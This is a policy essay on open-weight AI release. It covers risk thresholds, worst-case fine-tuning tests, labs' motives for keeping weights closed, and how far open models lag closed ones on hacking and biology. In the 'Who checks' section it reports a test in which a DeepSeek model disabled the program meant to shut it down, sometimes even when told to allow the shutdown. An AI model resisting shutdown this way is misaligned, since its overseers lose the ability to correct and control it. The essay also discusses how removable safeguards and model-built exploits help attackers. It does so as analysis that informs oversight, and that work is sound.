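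DeepSeek sorts models by comparing their capability on benchmarks, but a model that is weaker overall than its best open rival might still be stronger in virology. Under the formula, DeepSeek should compare scores for dangerous capability. If it relied on general benchmarks, it could release such a model at L1 without the tests that would reveal its strength in virology.

The policy also makes release depend on what other developers have released. If Moonshot or Alibaba released a much stronger model, a DeepSeek model that had needed approval and special tests at L2 would fall to L1, even though the model itself had not changed.

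### Small steps add up

The same dependence on other developers' releases affects every marginal rule. Suppose the best open model scores 60 and each developer may exceed it by 3 points. The first release reaches 63 and becomes the new baseline, so the next may reach 66. After n releases, the best open model may score

**W_n = 60 + 3n**

After ten releases it scores 90, 30 points higher than at the start, and every developer has followed the rule. If ten different companies made the releases, each could truthfully say that its own model added little.

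If the danger threshold is 70, the fourth release would cross it at 72. A developer who applied both rules would stop there, but the marginal rule alone would give no reason to stop. A smaller allowance only delays the crossing. If each release can add one point, the best open model reaches 70 with the tenth release.

Setting the allowance to zero would not solve the problem, because the measurements are too imprecise. Some results for gpt-oss had margins of error several points wide, so a model that is really 3 points better can look the same as its rival. A developer that approves a release because the difference is "within noise" is in effect allowing a difference as large as the margin of error.

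Another repair is to fix the baseline. If W₀ is the best open model's score on some agreed date, and M is the total increase that developers are prepared to accept from then on, the condition becomes

**W(θ) ≤ W₀ + M**

This stops the drift, but only because W₀ + M is a fixed number. That makes it an absolute threshold, so someone still has to decide how much danger is acceptable.

Wallace and colleagues warn that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could push open models to high or critical levels without any single release making a clear jump. Open models have since become far more capable. In August 2025, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss could complete one of OpenAI's simulated network attacks unaided. A year later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which produced working attacks on Chrome. The tests differ, but the change is clear even without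 a precise comparison.

The reasoning behind the marginal rule is still sound. If attackers can already download an equally dangerous model, an absolute rule may keep a new one from legitimate users while doing little to limit attackers. But when developers use the marginal rule alone, the least cautious developer sets the baseline for everyone.

### What a test may miss

Both rules depend on W(θ), the result of the best possible attack within the budget. A developer can only measure the best attack it tried. If Ŵ is the measured value, then

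**Ŵ(θ) ≤ W(θ)**

and a model can pass the test with Ŵ below T while W is above it. The gap can also widen after release. Researchers find better ways to train models and connect them to tools, and anyone who kept the file can apply them.

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why their result may be too low. Their training sets were fairly small and included no previously unknown software flaws of the kind real attackers use. Their tools were basic, and other researchers have improved results by having a model divide work among several copies of itself. An attacker might also restore knowledge by training the model on the biological documents that OpenAI filtered out.

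Some evidence suggests that an attacker would gain nothing quickly by restoring the biology documents filtered out of gpt-oss's training data. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but had seen about twice as much biological material in training. After both models had lost their refusals, they scored about the same on biology, so the filter had achieved little.

The cyber result looks more fragile. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up early. Better software around a model can reduce such failures, and developers everywhere are working on that software for ordinary commercial reasons. OpenAI replies that it had already trained the model extensively as an agent, used its best methods and found little left to gain. That is good evidence about what attackers could do in 2025, but weaker evidence about what they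 could do with the same weights and the methods of 2027.

An attacker may also start from a model that someone else has improved. METR notes that OpenAI's threat model left out a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for its own work and then publishes the new weights. If the start-up spends c, an attacker with budget B who starts from its version benefits from total spending of B + c. The original test still covers the new model if c is small, as with gpt-oss-safeguard, but if c is large, the original developer has tested too weak an attack, and the start-up may never test its version.

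Developers can respond by leaving a margin s, as DeepSeek requires at L3, and releasing only if Ŵ(θ) + s is below T. The margin has to cover both attacks the developer failed to find and attacks that others will invent later. Nobody knows how much to allow for future attacks, and a developer who is eager to release will be tempted to allow too little. Developers could check their guesses against past progress by retesting old open models each year with new methods and publishing how much the scores had risen.

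Wallace and colleagues do not expect this approach to work indefinitely. If capabilities keep growing at a similar pace, they write, even small open models may reach High capability. Developers would then need new ways to release weights safely, and the researchers suggest methods that stop users from training a model for certain tasks. These tamper-resistant methods have done poorly when outsiders tested them. Developers can use a worst-case test to identify when a model has become too dangerous to release without lasting safeguards, but they would still need to find those safeguards.

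### Who checks

Developers mostly check themselves. OpenAI's decision went through its own advisory group, Thinking Machines chose its own outside testers, and DeepSeek's policy calls for an internal record of the safety margin at L3.

Outsiders can test a model once it is available, but by then it is too late to affect its release. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety organisation, ran 34 checks on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 through DeepSeek's public service. UA.News' *Tests reveal gaps in DeepSeek model’s safeguards* reports that the model disabled the program meant to shut it down in 39 per cent of tests in which it was warned of the shutdown, and in 2 per cent when it was also told to allow it. Fangcun AI had no funding or special access from DeepSeek, which makes its work more independent than METR's review of gpt-oss. But it tested the model only as DeepSeek serves it, so its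 results don't show what an attacker could turn the model into.

Governments have more power to stop a release. Tech Policy Press argues that Beijing could certainly prevent Chinese companies from publishing weights, and infers from its inaction that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Beijing may be starting to intervene. Ding and Anderson report that China's Ministry of Commerce proposed in October 2026 to ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks, and that "world-leading" models could face restrictions on use abroad. Such a rule would presumably cover published weights, since anyone can download them, and it would add a government check at about the point where DeepSeek's L3 begins.

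Tencent and Moonshot have since reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models. For any model that people can download, they would also have to show that fine-tuning doesn't bring those abilities back.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to manage systemic risks. The European Commission (2025) describes the safety chapter of its code of practice as a way to meet this requirement. Özcan and colleagues consider such binding law to be in its early stages, and want shared standards that set stricter release conditions for more capable models.

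METR makes a more modest proposal, that developers publish their danger thresholds in advance and keep them the same from one model to the next. If new tests made fixed thresholds impractical, developers would give updated ones to the public or to outside reviewers before each evaluation began. A reviewer could then compare a model's worst-case score with a limit the developer set before knowing the score.

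## Are these the reasons frontier labs keep weights closed?

The safety case for closed weights can be correct even if it isn't why companies keep them closed. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed and sell access to them. They would lose much of that business if anyone could download the models. Safety and revenue both favour keeping a frontier model closed, so we can infer little about a lab's reasons from the decision alone. The labs' own statements provide some evidence, but their behaviour provides more in the few cases where safety and revenue favour different decisions.

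### OpenAI: from GPT-2 to GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but released only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million weights, because it feared that people would use the largest to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk. It released the larger versions in stages and published the last, with 1.5 billion weights, that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI was worried about what the model could do, and wanted to watch how people used the smaller versions before it released the largest, which it couldn't take back. GPT-2 had no refusal training, so OpenAI can't have been worried about people removing it.

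OpenAI had no language model business to protect at the time. It began selling access in June 2020, with GPT-3, and gave three reasons for offering a paid service instead of the weights. Revenue would help pay for its research. The models were so large that few outsiders could run them. And OpenAI could respond to misuse by adjusting access to a service, but not to a published model. This is still one of the frankest explanations any lab has given. OpenAI listed revenue first and safety last, though the order may mean nothing.

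OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, withheld the model's size, design, training data and computing, citing both competition and safety. These were reasons for withholding information about the model, though people often quote them as the reason for keeping its weights closed. Removing a model's refusals doesn't require knowing its training data. The information would be very useful to a rival building a similar model, so withholding it mainly protects against copying. It may also improve safety by slowing the spread of dangerous models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point, and that he expected safety to matter more as models became more powerful.

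By 2025, when OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, its deliberations centred on the fact that others could remove a model's safeguards and that OpenAI could not reverse a release. OpenAI has cited safety throughout, but its specific concern has changed, and from 2020 to 2023 it also openly gave commercial reasons.

### Anthropic: reasons for caution about other people's models

Amodei's post of 27 July 2026 contains the most direct statement of the safety case by the head of a frontier lab, including the points about guardrails, monitoring and recall. But those points address misuse and badly aligned models, which he calls his secondary concern. Anthropic published the post during a dispute over Chinese models, and his primary concern is that an authoritarian government might build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. He thinks this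 danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are open, because the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security service.

He also calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thinks tests should determine whether open models add risk, and he wants safety tests to be mandatory before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

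The post is about what governments should do with models in general, not why Anthropic keeps its own weights closed. The reasons it gives apply to a model such as Mythos 5.1, which can write working attacks on browsers, but much less to Anthropic's weaker models. If a harmless open model is a public good, Anthropic could provide one, but it had published no weights by late 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's indicator.

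### Google: an open family beside a closed one

Google has kept Gemini closed while publishing Gemma, a family of smaller models built with the same research. In its 2024 technical report on Gemma, Google acknowledged that releasing weights is irreversible but judged that Gemma would add negligible risk because people already had access to larger systems. This reasoning about added risk explains why Google felt able to release Gemma's weights, but not why it keeps Gemini's closed.

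Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closer to giving the removal of safeguards as a reason for keeping weights closed. It calls for stronger protection against theft of the weights as models gain dangerous capabilities, partly because someone who obtained them could remove the safeguards. The company could hardly deny that the same risk applies to published weights.

### Meta's change of course

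Meta has changed its policy more than any other large American lab, so its record offers the best chance of seeing which reasons matter.

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that it made sense for Meta to publish its Llama models because, unlike closed developers, it did not make its money by selling access to models. He also argued that open models would be safer. A year later, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he warned that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, which he did not specify, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

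Meta launched its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without publishing the weights. At first it used the model in its own products and offered selected partners a private preview. Fortune (2026) noted that this made Muse Spark even more proprietary than rivals' paid models. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, later told Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", particularly in biology, according to Telecomlive's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy*.

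Meta's own tests partly support him. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from the same month, rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, because Meta could not rule out that the model would materially help an attacker. Meta brought the rating down to "moderate or lower" by training the model to refuse, detecting people who persistently tried to misuse it, and monitoring users' behaviour over longer periods. If Meta had published the weights, none of these safeguards would reliably have survived. Meta was explaining why it could put the model in its own app, but the same reasoning is a good argument for not publishing the weights.

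The report also contains evidence that weakens the argument. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-source models on tests of the main obstacles to carrying out an attack. These are the scores for Muse Spark and the best of the three:

| Obstacle tested | Muse Spark | Best open-source model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 |

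On these tests, someone planning a biological attack could already download a model at least as useful as Muse Spark. A developer that used only a marginal rule would have had little reason to keep Muse Spark closed over biology, though it might have had one over chemistry. Meta's "high risk" rating doesn't conflict with this result because it follows an absolute standard. But Wang singled out biology, where Muse Spark had no lead over the best open model on these tests.

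In August Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a model of 30 billion weights that it distilled from Muse. It used the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits nearly any use (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published the same day, Zuckerberg wrote that the most dangerous scenario for the balance of power would be leading labs "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves". He promised to release "some" open models, and to let Meta's independent board approve the safety criteria for releases and check each model against them.

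On 12 October Meta launched Muse Wonder and kept it closed. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes it as Meta's most capable series. Three days later Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a full-size model with 816 billion weights, as Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for fine-tuning it on the day of release.

The release is hard to reconcile with Meta's reasoning in April. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) explains that the company gave the model additional safety training because its weights are open, and that the model met the thresholds in its risk framework. But people can remove additional refusal training from large models for a few thousand dollars. Perhaps Meta also removed dangerous knowledge from the open version, or decided that open rivals had made the remaining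 risk acceptable. The announcement doesn't explain whether either was a reason for the release. If Meta relied mainly on the new refusals, it is less concerned that safeguards can be removed than its earlier decision suggested.

Wang has since cited security and performance as reasons for generally not opening Meta's most advanced models, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). Security is a safety reason, but "performance" could mean several things, including Meta's wish to stay ahead of its rivals.

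The table sorts the reasons in these statements.

| Company | Removable safeguards | Loss of monitoring or recall | Dangerous capability | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for gpt-oss | Yes, since GPT-3 | Yes, since GPT-2 | Revenue, size of the models, competition |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Google | Yes, for stolen weights | Yes, for Gemma | Yes | None |
| Meta | Implied by its Muse Spark tests | Implied by its Muse Spark tests | Yes | Performance |

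### Commercial explanations

The most obvious commercial reason is revenue. Once a model's weights are public, other companies can host it without paying to train it, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running it. Seven services offered Muse Spark Open on the day Meta released it. Meta charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for the closed Muse Wonder, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*. It would struggle to keep those prices if seven competitors sold the same model. A licence can protect some of the income. Meta limits commercial use of Muse Spark Open but lets many developers use it free.

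Companies differ in how much they depend on this income. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta and Google can subsidise their models with advertising, unlike labs that rely on subscriptions and paid access. Anthropic, one of those labs, reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 and is preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Investors would presumably value it at much less if its best model were free to download.

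Meta's move to closed weights is also consistent with a revenue motive. In 2024 Zuckerberg said Meta could afford openness because it did not sell access to its models, and by October 2026 Meta was selling access and keeping its best model closed. But Meta had little income from access to lose when it kept Muse Spark's weights closed in April, because it was offering outsiders only a private preview. It may have been planning for future sales or had another reason.

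One such reason is to prevent copying. A competitor with the weights can study the model's design and train it further, which is much easier than imitating its answers. The Next Web (2026) called this the "more candid reading" of Meta's decision to close Muse Spark. Zuckerberg wrote in August that rivals copy innovations within months and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". A company that thinks this way will publish a model only when it has a better one or soon will. Meta released Muse Spark's weights three days after launching Muse Wonder, and OpenAI published gpt-oss two days before launching GPT-5. But a company concerned about safety might choose the same timing, since releasing an older model usually adds less danger.

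The cost of training is a weaker explanation on its own. By the time a company decides whether to publish the weights, it has already spent the money, and keeping them secret won't get it back. Training costs strengthen the revenue motive, because the company needs money to pay for the next model. They might also lead a company to release the weights of cheap models and keep those of expensive ones closed, which would fit Gemma and Muse Glimmer but not an 816-billion-weight release.

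Legal risk deserves more attention as a possible reason for keeping weights closed. Models can memorise passages from their training data, and Anthropic has paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. A company that hosts its model can filter out answers that reproduce protected text. If it published the weights, any author's lawyers could search the model for memorised passages without restriction, and the company could not correct the copies. Someone harmed with the help of a published model might also sue. A company worried about such lawsuits would have good reason not to say so, because its opponents could quote the admission in court. The absence of this reason from the labs' statements is therefore no evidence that they don't hold it, though there is little direct evidence that they do.

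### When is a reason decisive?

A reason is sound if the facts support it, and decisive if the company would have acted differently without it. Let G be what a company expects to gain by publishing a model, such as reputation and outside improvements. Let K be the business it expects to lose, and S the weight it gives to the risk of misuse. It publishes the model when

**G > K + S**

Safety is decisive when G is greater than K but less than K + S, because the company would then publish if the danger disappeared. If G = 3, K = 10 and S = 5, in invented units, the company keeps the model closed and would still do so if S fell to zero. Its concern about safety is real, and may be well founded, but doesn't determine the outcome. If K were 1 instead, the same concern would be decisive.

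Outsiders can't see these quantities, but they can look for models where S should be close to zero. If a company publishes the weights of those models, it probably keeps its other models closed for safety, and if it doesn't, it must have some further reason.

### Would labs publish fine-tune-proof weights?

Nobody can directly test whether labs would release their weights if fine-tune-proofing worked, since no method works well enough. The closest substitute is to look at how labs treat models without dangerous capabilities, because removing such a model's refusals gives an attacker little help in causing mass harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all published models that they judged to fall below their danger thresholds or to add little risk. That suggests a successful defence might lead them to open somewhat stronger models than they do now. But they chose models they could give away without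 losing much, and none of them has published its flagship as a result of finding it safe.

Anthropic does worse on this test. It sells small, inexpensive models as well as frontier ones, and by late 2025 it had not published the weights of either kind. It could reply that Chinese competitors could study even a small Claude model to learn Anthropic's training methods, which would add to the danger Amodei ranks first. That reply is consistent with his post, but if this is Anthropic's reason, fine-tune-proofing would not change its decision, because it doesn't stop a competitor from studying the weights.

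Fine-tune-proofing also solves only part of the safety problem. A company could accept that nobody can remove a model's refusals and still want to monitor the model's use, or to withdraw it if someone found a new jailbreak. So if a lab refused to publish fine-tune-proof weights, that would show that the risk of people removing safeguards had not been its deciding reason for keeping weights closed, but not that its safety argument was insincere.

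A lab's research spending is also evidence of its reasons. If a lab wanted to publish its models and only the ease of removing safeguards stopped it, it would have a strong reason to look for safeguards that are harder to remove. Anthropic helped develop GRAM, the method for putting dangerous knowledge in removable modules. But a company can also use GRAM to give different customers different versions of a hosted model, so the work doesn't show that Anthropic intends to publish weights. Thinking Machines, which already publishes weights, has more clearly connected its research grants to safer release.

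### Do labs publish their retired models?

The safety reason is weakest for a model that a lab no longer sells and that open models surpassed long ago, because an attacker would gain nothing from it that isn't already available.

In August 2025, OpenAI described gpt-oss as its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had therefore not released the weights of the original GPT-4 or of GPT-3, which was five years old and much weaker than gpt-oss. Anthropic had not released the weights of Claude 2, a 2023 model, and Google had released new Gemma models rather than old versions of Gemini. Concern about misuse can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic kept GPT-3 and Claude 2 closed after they or others had released much stronger open-weight models.

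Lost sales are no better an explanation for keeping retired models closed, since hardly anyone would pay for them. Companies may fear copying, because a retired model can share parts of its design or training data with its successors. Legal exposure fits particularly well, since text a model has memorised keeps its legal protection as the model ages. Release may also not be worth the work. Someone would have to prepare the files, test the model, check it for personal data and answer complaints, all for a product that few people want. In the formula, K and S may both be small, but G is smaller still.

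xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows that a frontier lab can do it. It published Grok 2.5 in August 2025, after it had moved on to better models. The licence for Grok 2.5 forbids people from using it to train other companies' models, which suggests that xAI was more worried about copying than about misuse.

Retired models are the strongest evidence that labs keep weights closed for reasons besides safety. They are much weaker evidence about current models, because a company may not have bothered to release an old model and still keep a new one closed over safety concerns.

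### Do defenders of open weights publish their own best models?

Google and OpenAI signed the July 2026 letter against restrictions on open weights after initially staying out, leaving Anthropic the only frontier lab that had declined. Axios observed that Anthropic was now alone in defending a business model that all three still depend on. Meta, another signatory, has published more than the others but keeps Muse Wonder closed.

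This isn't necessarily hypocrisy, because the letter opposed a ban, and a company can want others to be free to publish without wanting to publish its own best work. But signing required little sacrifice, so the letter is poor evidence of what its signatories believe. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance while insisting he* adds that OpenAI is reportedly still lobbying against open weights despite having signed, but names no source.

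OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic disagree in public about how dangerous open weights are, yet all four keep the weights of their best models closed. A shared commercial interest would explain this more easily than a shared view of safety. The pattern also holds in China, where Alibaba had published only its less capable models by late 2025, while Moonshot and Z.ai, which were trying to catch up with better-known American companies, published their strongest. A challenger has fewer paying customers to lose and more to gain from being widely used. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese companies face different laws and customers, and because DeepSeek's new policy makes release depend on capability.

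### Do labs protect what they keep closed?

A company that keeps weights closed so that it can use filters and monitoring should be willing to pay for good safeguards. In FAR.AI's jailbreak tests of July 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held up far better than Google's and xAI's.

Anthropic and OpenAI have spent money on safeguards that annoy some legitimate customers, and both reserve their models' strongest cyber abilities for selected users. This supports the explanation that they keep weights closed for safety. A company interested only in revenue would sell its strongest product to more people, unless it expected a scandal or government action to cost it more than the lost sales.

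The results for Google and xAI are harder to reconcile with keeping weights closed for safety. A safeguard that costs $58 to defeat, like xAI's, gives the public little reason to prefer a closed model to an open one, and a company that left it in place was probably not keeping its weights closed mainly to preserve it. Either company might reply that its model had less dangerous knowledge to protect, or that monitoring would catch what the filters missed.

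### The charge of protectionism

Critics including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of open weights to protect itself from cheaper competitors (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*). The accusation spread in July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to American frontier models at a fraction of the cost and while officials in Washington were considering measures against Chinese models.

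Amodei answers that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He grants that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition, but says "that has never been my goal" and argues that such a ban would do nothing about criminals or hostile governments. This is a good answer to the simplest form of the charge, because a company that mainly wanted protection would be unlikely to argue so plainly that the most protective measure available was useless.

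The policies Amodei supports could still benefit Anthropic commercially. Tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against large-scale distillation would both hold back its cheapest competitors. Mandatory testing would apply to Claude as well, but a large company can absorb the cost more easily than a small one, and a developer of open weights would have to show that its model was safe after fine-tuning. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, but a start-up that built a highly capable model would still have to bear the cost of testing.

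Still, Anthropic could benefit from these policies and be right about them, and its opponents have financial interests too. Nvidia, whose chief executive led the letter, sells chips to people who run open models. Zuckerberg wants the law to protect distillation, which would help Meta catch up with its rivals. Nearly everyone who knows enough about frontier models to give expert testimony has money at stake, so the critics' point is a reason to check Amodei's claims independently. Researchers with no stake in Anthropic have also found that safeguards can be removed and that releasing weights is irreversible, as he claims.

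### What can be known about motives

Commercial interest and safety would each probably be enough reason for Anthropic to keep the weights of its strongest models closed. Publishing the weights of Mythos 5.1 would mean giving up much of its business, and the company already considers the model too dangerous to sell to the general public. If either reason is enough, neither is decisive in the sense above, because removing one would not change the decision. For Anthropic's older and weaker models, safety is probably not what keeps the weights closed.

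OpenAI's record is similar at the frontier, but it has twice released model weights after deciding the models were safe enough, and it delayed gpt-oss to test it. Safety therefore seems to determine some of its choices about models it can afford to give away. Google's record is similar to OpenAI's, though there is less evidence about why it keeps Gemini closed.

Muse Spark, which Meta kept closed in April 2026, is the best candidate for a frontier model withheld mainly because of its dangers. Meta had a history of publishing the weights of its best models, it earned little revenue from access, and its tests had found a high risk. But Meta was also preparing to compete for paying customers, and it released the weights of a later version after launching a better one. Outsiders can't determine which reason mattered more in April.

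Internal records might settle some of these cases, but perhaps not all. Executives disagree, and someone whose income depends on closed models may sincerely come to believe that open ones are dangerous. Amodei and Zuckerberg could each be completely honest about their goals and still be influenced by their positions.

Labs could make their motives easier to judge by committing in advance to conditions for releasing weights. A lab could promise to publish the weights of each retired model once several open models had surpassed it on tests of dangerous capability, or state what a defence against fine-tuning would have to withstand before it would release a stronger model. If safety were the lab's real reason for keeping weights closed, it would give up little by making such a promise.

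## Does withholding weights reduce risk when comparable models are open?

A lab that withholds a dangerous model keeps its abilities from attackers only until somebody publishes a model about as capable. By most estimates from 2026, that takes four to seven months. The benefit of withholding therefore depends on what defenders do in that time and on whether the next developer to reach the same level also withholds its model.

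### How far behind are open models?

In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. OpenAI's closed models improved by about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

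A simple way to turn scores into a lag comes from yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?* If an open model came out on date D, and T is the first date on which any closed model scored at least as high, then

**lag = D − T**

On Epoch's index, for example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, had scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind. A single comparison like this is noisy, because Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 (148.4 to 159.3) covers the scores of both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. An average over several models is more reliable.

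In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking ability alone, using two kinds of test. The first consists of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. In the second, a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has few such networks and a model may stall through poor planning rather than lack of hacking skill.

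AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to eight months. Newer estimates are at the upper end of this range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in hacking for GLM-5.3, and one of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

| Published | What the estimate covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
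| October 2025 | General ability (Epoch AI) | About 3 |
| December 2025 | General ability (AISI) | 4 to 8 |
| May 2026 | General ability (Epoch AI) | 4 |
| July 2026 | Hacking (AISI) | 4 to 7 |
| September 2026 | Visual reasoning (Epoch AI) | About 7 |
| October 2026 | Hacking (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 |

The tests differ too much for the table to show a trend, but AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed, from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025.

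Public tests may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) checked this with a programming test it had never published, so no developer could have trained on it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, against 61 for Opus 4.8 and 80 for Claude Mythos Preview. On a popular public test, the same three models scored 75, 87 and 90. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 equal in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

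### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Estimates of the lag compare models' capabilities. SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, also looked at whether GLM-5.2 refused requests. According to The Next Web, which relied on a TechCrunch report, SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. An attacker might therefore get more help from GLM-5.2, the weaker model, even without removing its refusals.

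GLM-5.2 has refusal training, and it refused most of the 30 requests CAISI sent that openly stated a malicious purpose. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build an attack without saying why. Its refusals seem to depend on stated intentions, which an attacker can leave out.

Kimi K3 followed on 16 July 2026. The Wire China reports that within a day it had displaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of a popular ranking for one kind of programming, a first for a Chinese model. It did much less well at hacking. CAISI (2026), working with AISI, tested it on 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best closed models did so for 20 flaws on average. In the simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between 28 and 29 for the leading American models. It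 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

So Kimi K3 changed the political debate more than it changed what attackers could do. Moonshot has since published the weights, according to TechInformed.

About a month later, GLM-5.3 changed what attackers could do. On the same Chrome test, it built complete attacks almost as often as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find flaws, through practice in controlled environments. A developer that concentrates on one dangerous skill can therefore catch up faster in that skill than the average lag across many abilities suggests. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026)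 describes a further test by Anthropic, in which the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack with 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40 in fees.

### What can defenders do with a few months?

Anthropic used the time before GLM-5.3 to give selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues write that the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That number comes from Anthropic and doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities were repaired.

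Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides a better documented case. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Early access doesn't explain the whole increase, which Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes both to more capable models and to the company's better techniques for using them. Still, few delays in publishing a model have probably had such a visible benefit. Mozilla predicts in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders can now win "decisively".

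Firefox is easy to patch because it has full-time security staff and can send updates to its users. A software developer who blogs as jyn argues that finding and fixing flaws has become quick, but installing the fixes is still slow. Some critical systems need a technician on site or a slow, staged update to avoid an outage, and a repaired version of Linux doesn't protect a power grid that runs a 2012 version of Windows.

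Publishing a fix can help attackers until users install it, because a model can work out the flaw from the fix. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security fixes, and it built working attacks from eight of them. Epoch AI reports that by October an open model, GLM-5.3, could also build working attacks from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. It did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each.

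Let d be the number of months defenders need to finish, counting from when they first get access to a dangerous closed model, and let L be the months before a comparable model is open. People are then exposed for

**max(0, d − L)**

months, compared with d months if the lab had published its model at once. The difference is whichever is smaller, d or L. With an invented lag of six months and invented values for d:

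| What needs protecting | Months needed (d) | Exposed if published at once | Exposed after a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A browser that updates itself | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A hospital's computers | 18 | 18 | 12 |
| A population, against a new pathogen | 60 | 60 | 54 |

The delay removes all of the danger from the browser exploit but only a tenth of the danger from the pathogen. Those six months still matter, because an attack during them could kill a great many people, but they are too short to build the defence. In biology, the useful policy would be to keep such models closed until vaccines, protective equipment and detection are ready, which one lab can't do alone if others publish theirs.

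All of this assumes that defenders start immediately and that attackers are shut out. Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Defenders outside the programme also start late, because they can't use the model to search their own systems.

### What if other developers hold back too?

Attackers get a dangerous capability when the first developer publishes it. If developers 1 to n would publish at times t₁ to tₙ, that moment is

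**T = min(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)**

In a hypothetical example, lab A reaches the capability in month 0, lab B in month 6 and lab C in month 9. If A publishes its weights, the capability is openly available from month 0. If A withholds its weights and B publishes, open access begins in month 6, so A's decision delays it by six months. If B also withholds and C publishes, open access begins in month 9. If all three withhold their weights, attackers have to steal a model or build one themselves.

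Once B has published, though, A does not reduce misuse by keeping a model of the same ability closed. Withholding weights helps only with newer models that are ahead of everything open. Under the formula, B also bears a good deal of responsibility. Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview determined what attackers could download in April, but from August Z.ai's decision about GLM-5.3 determined it.

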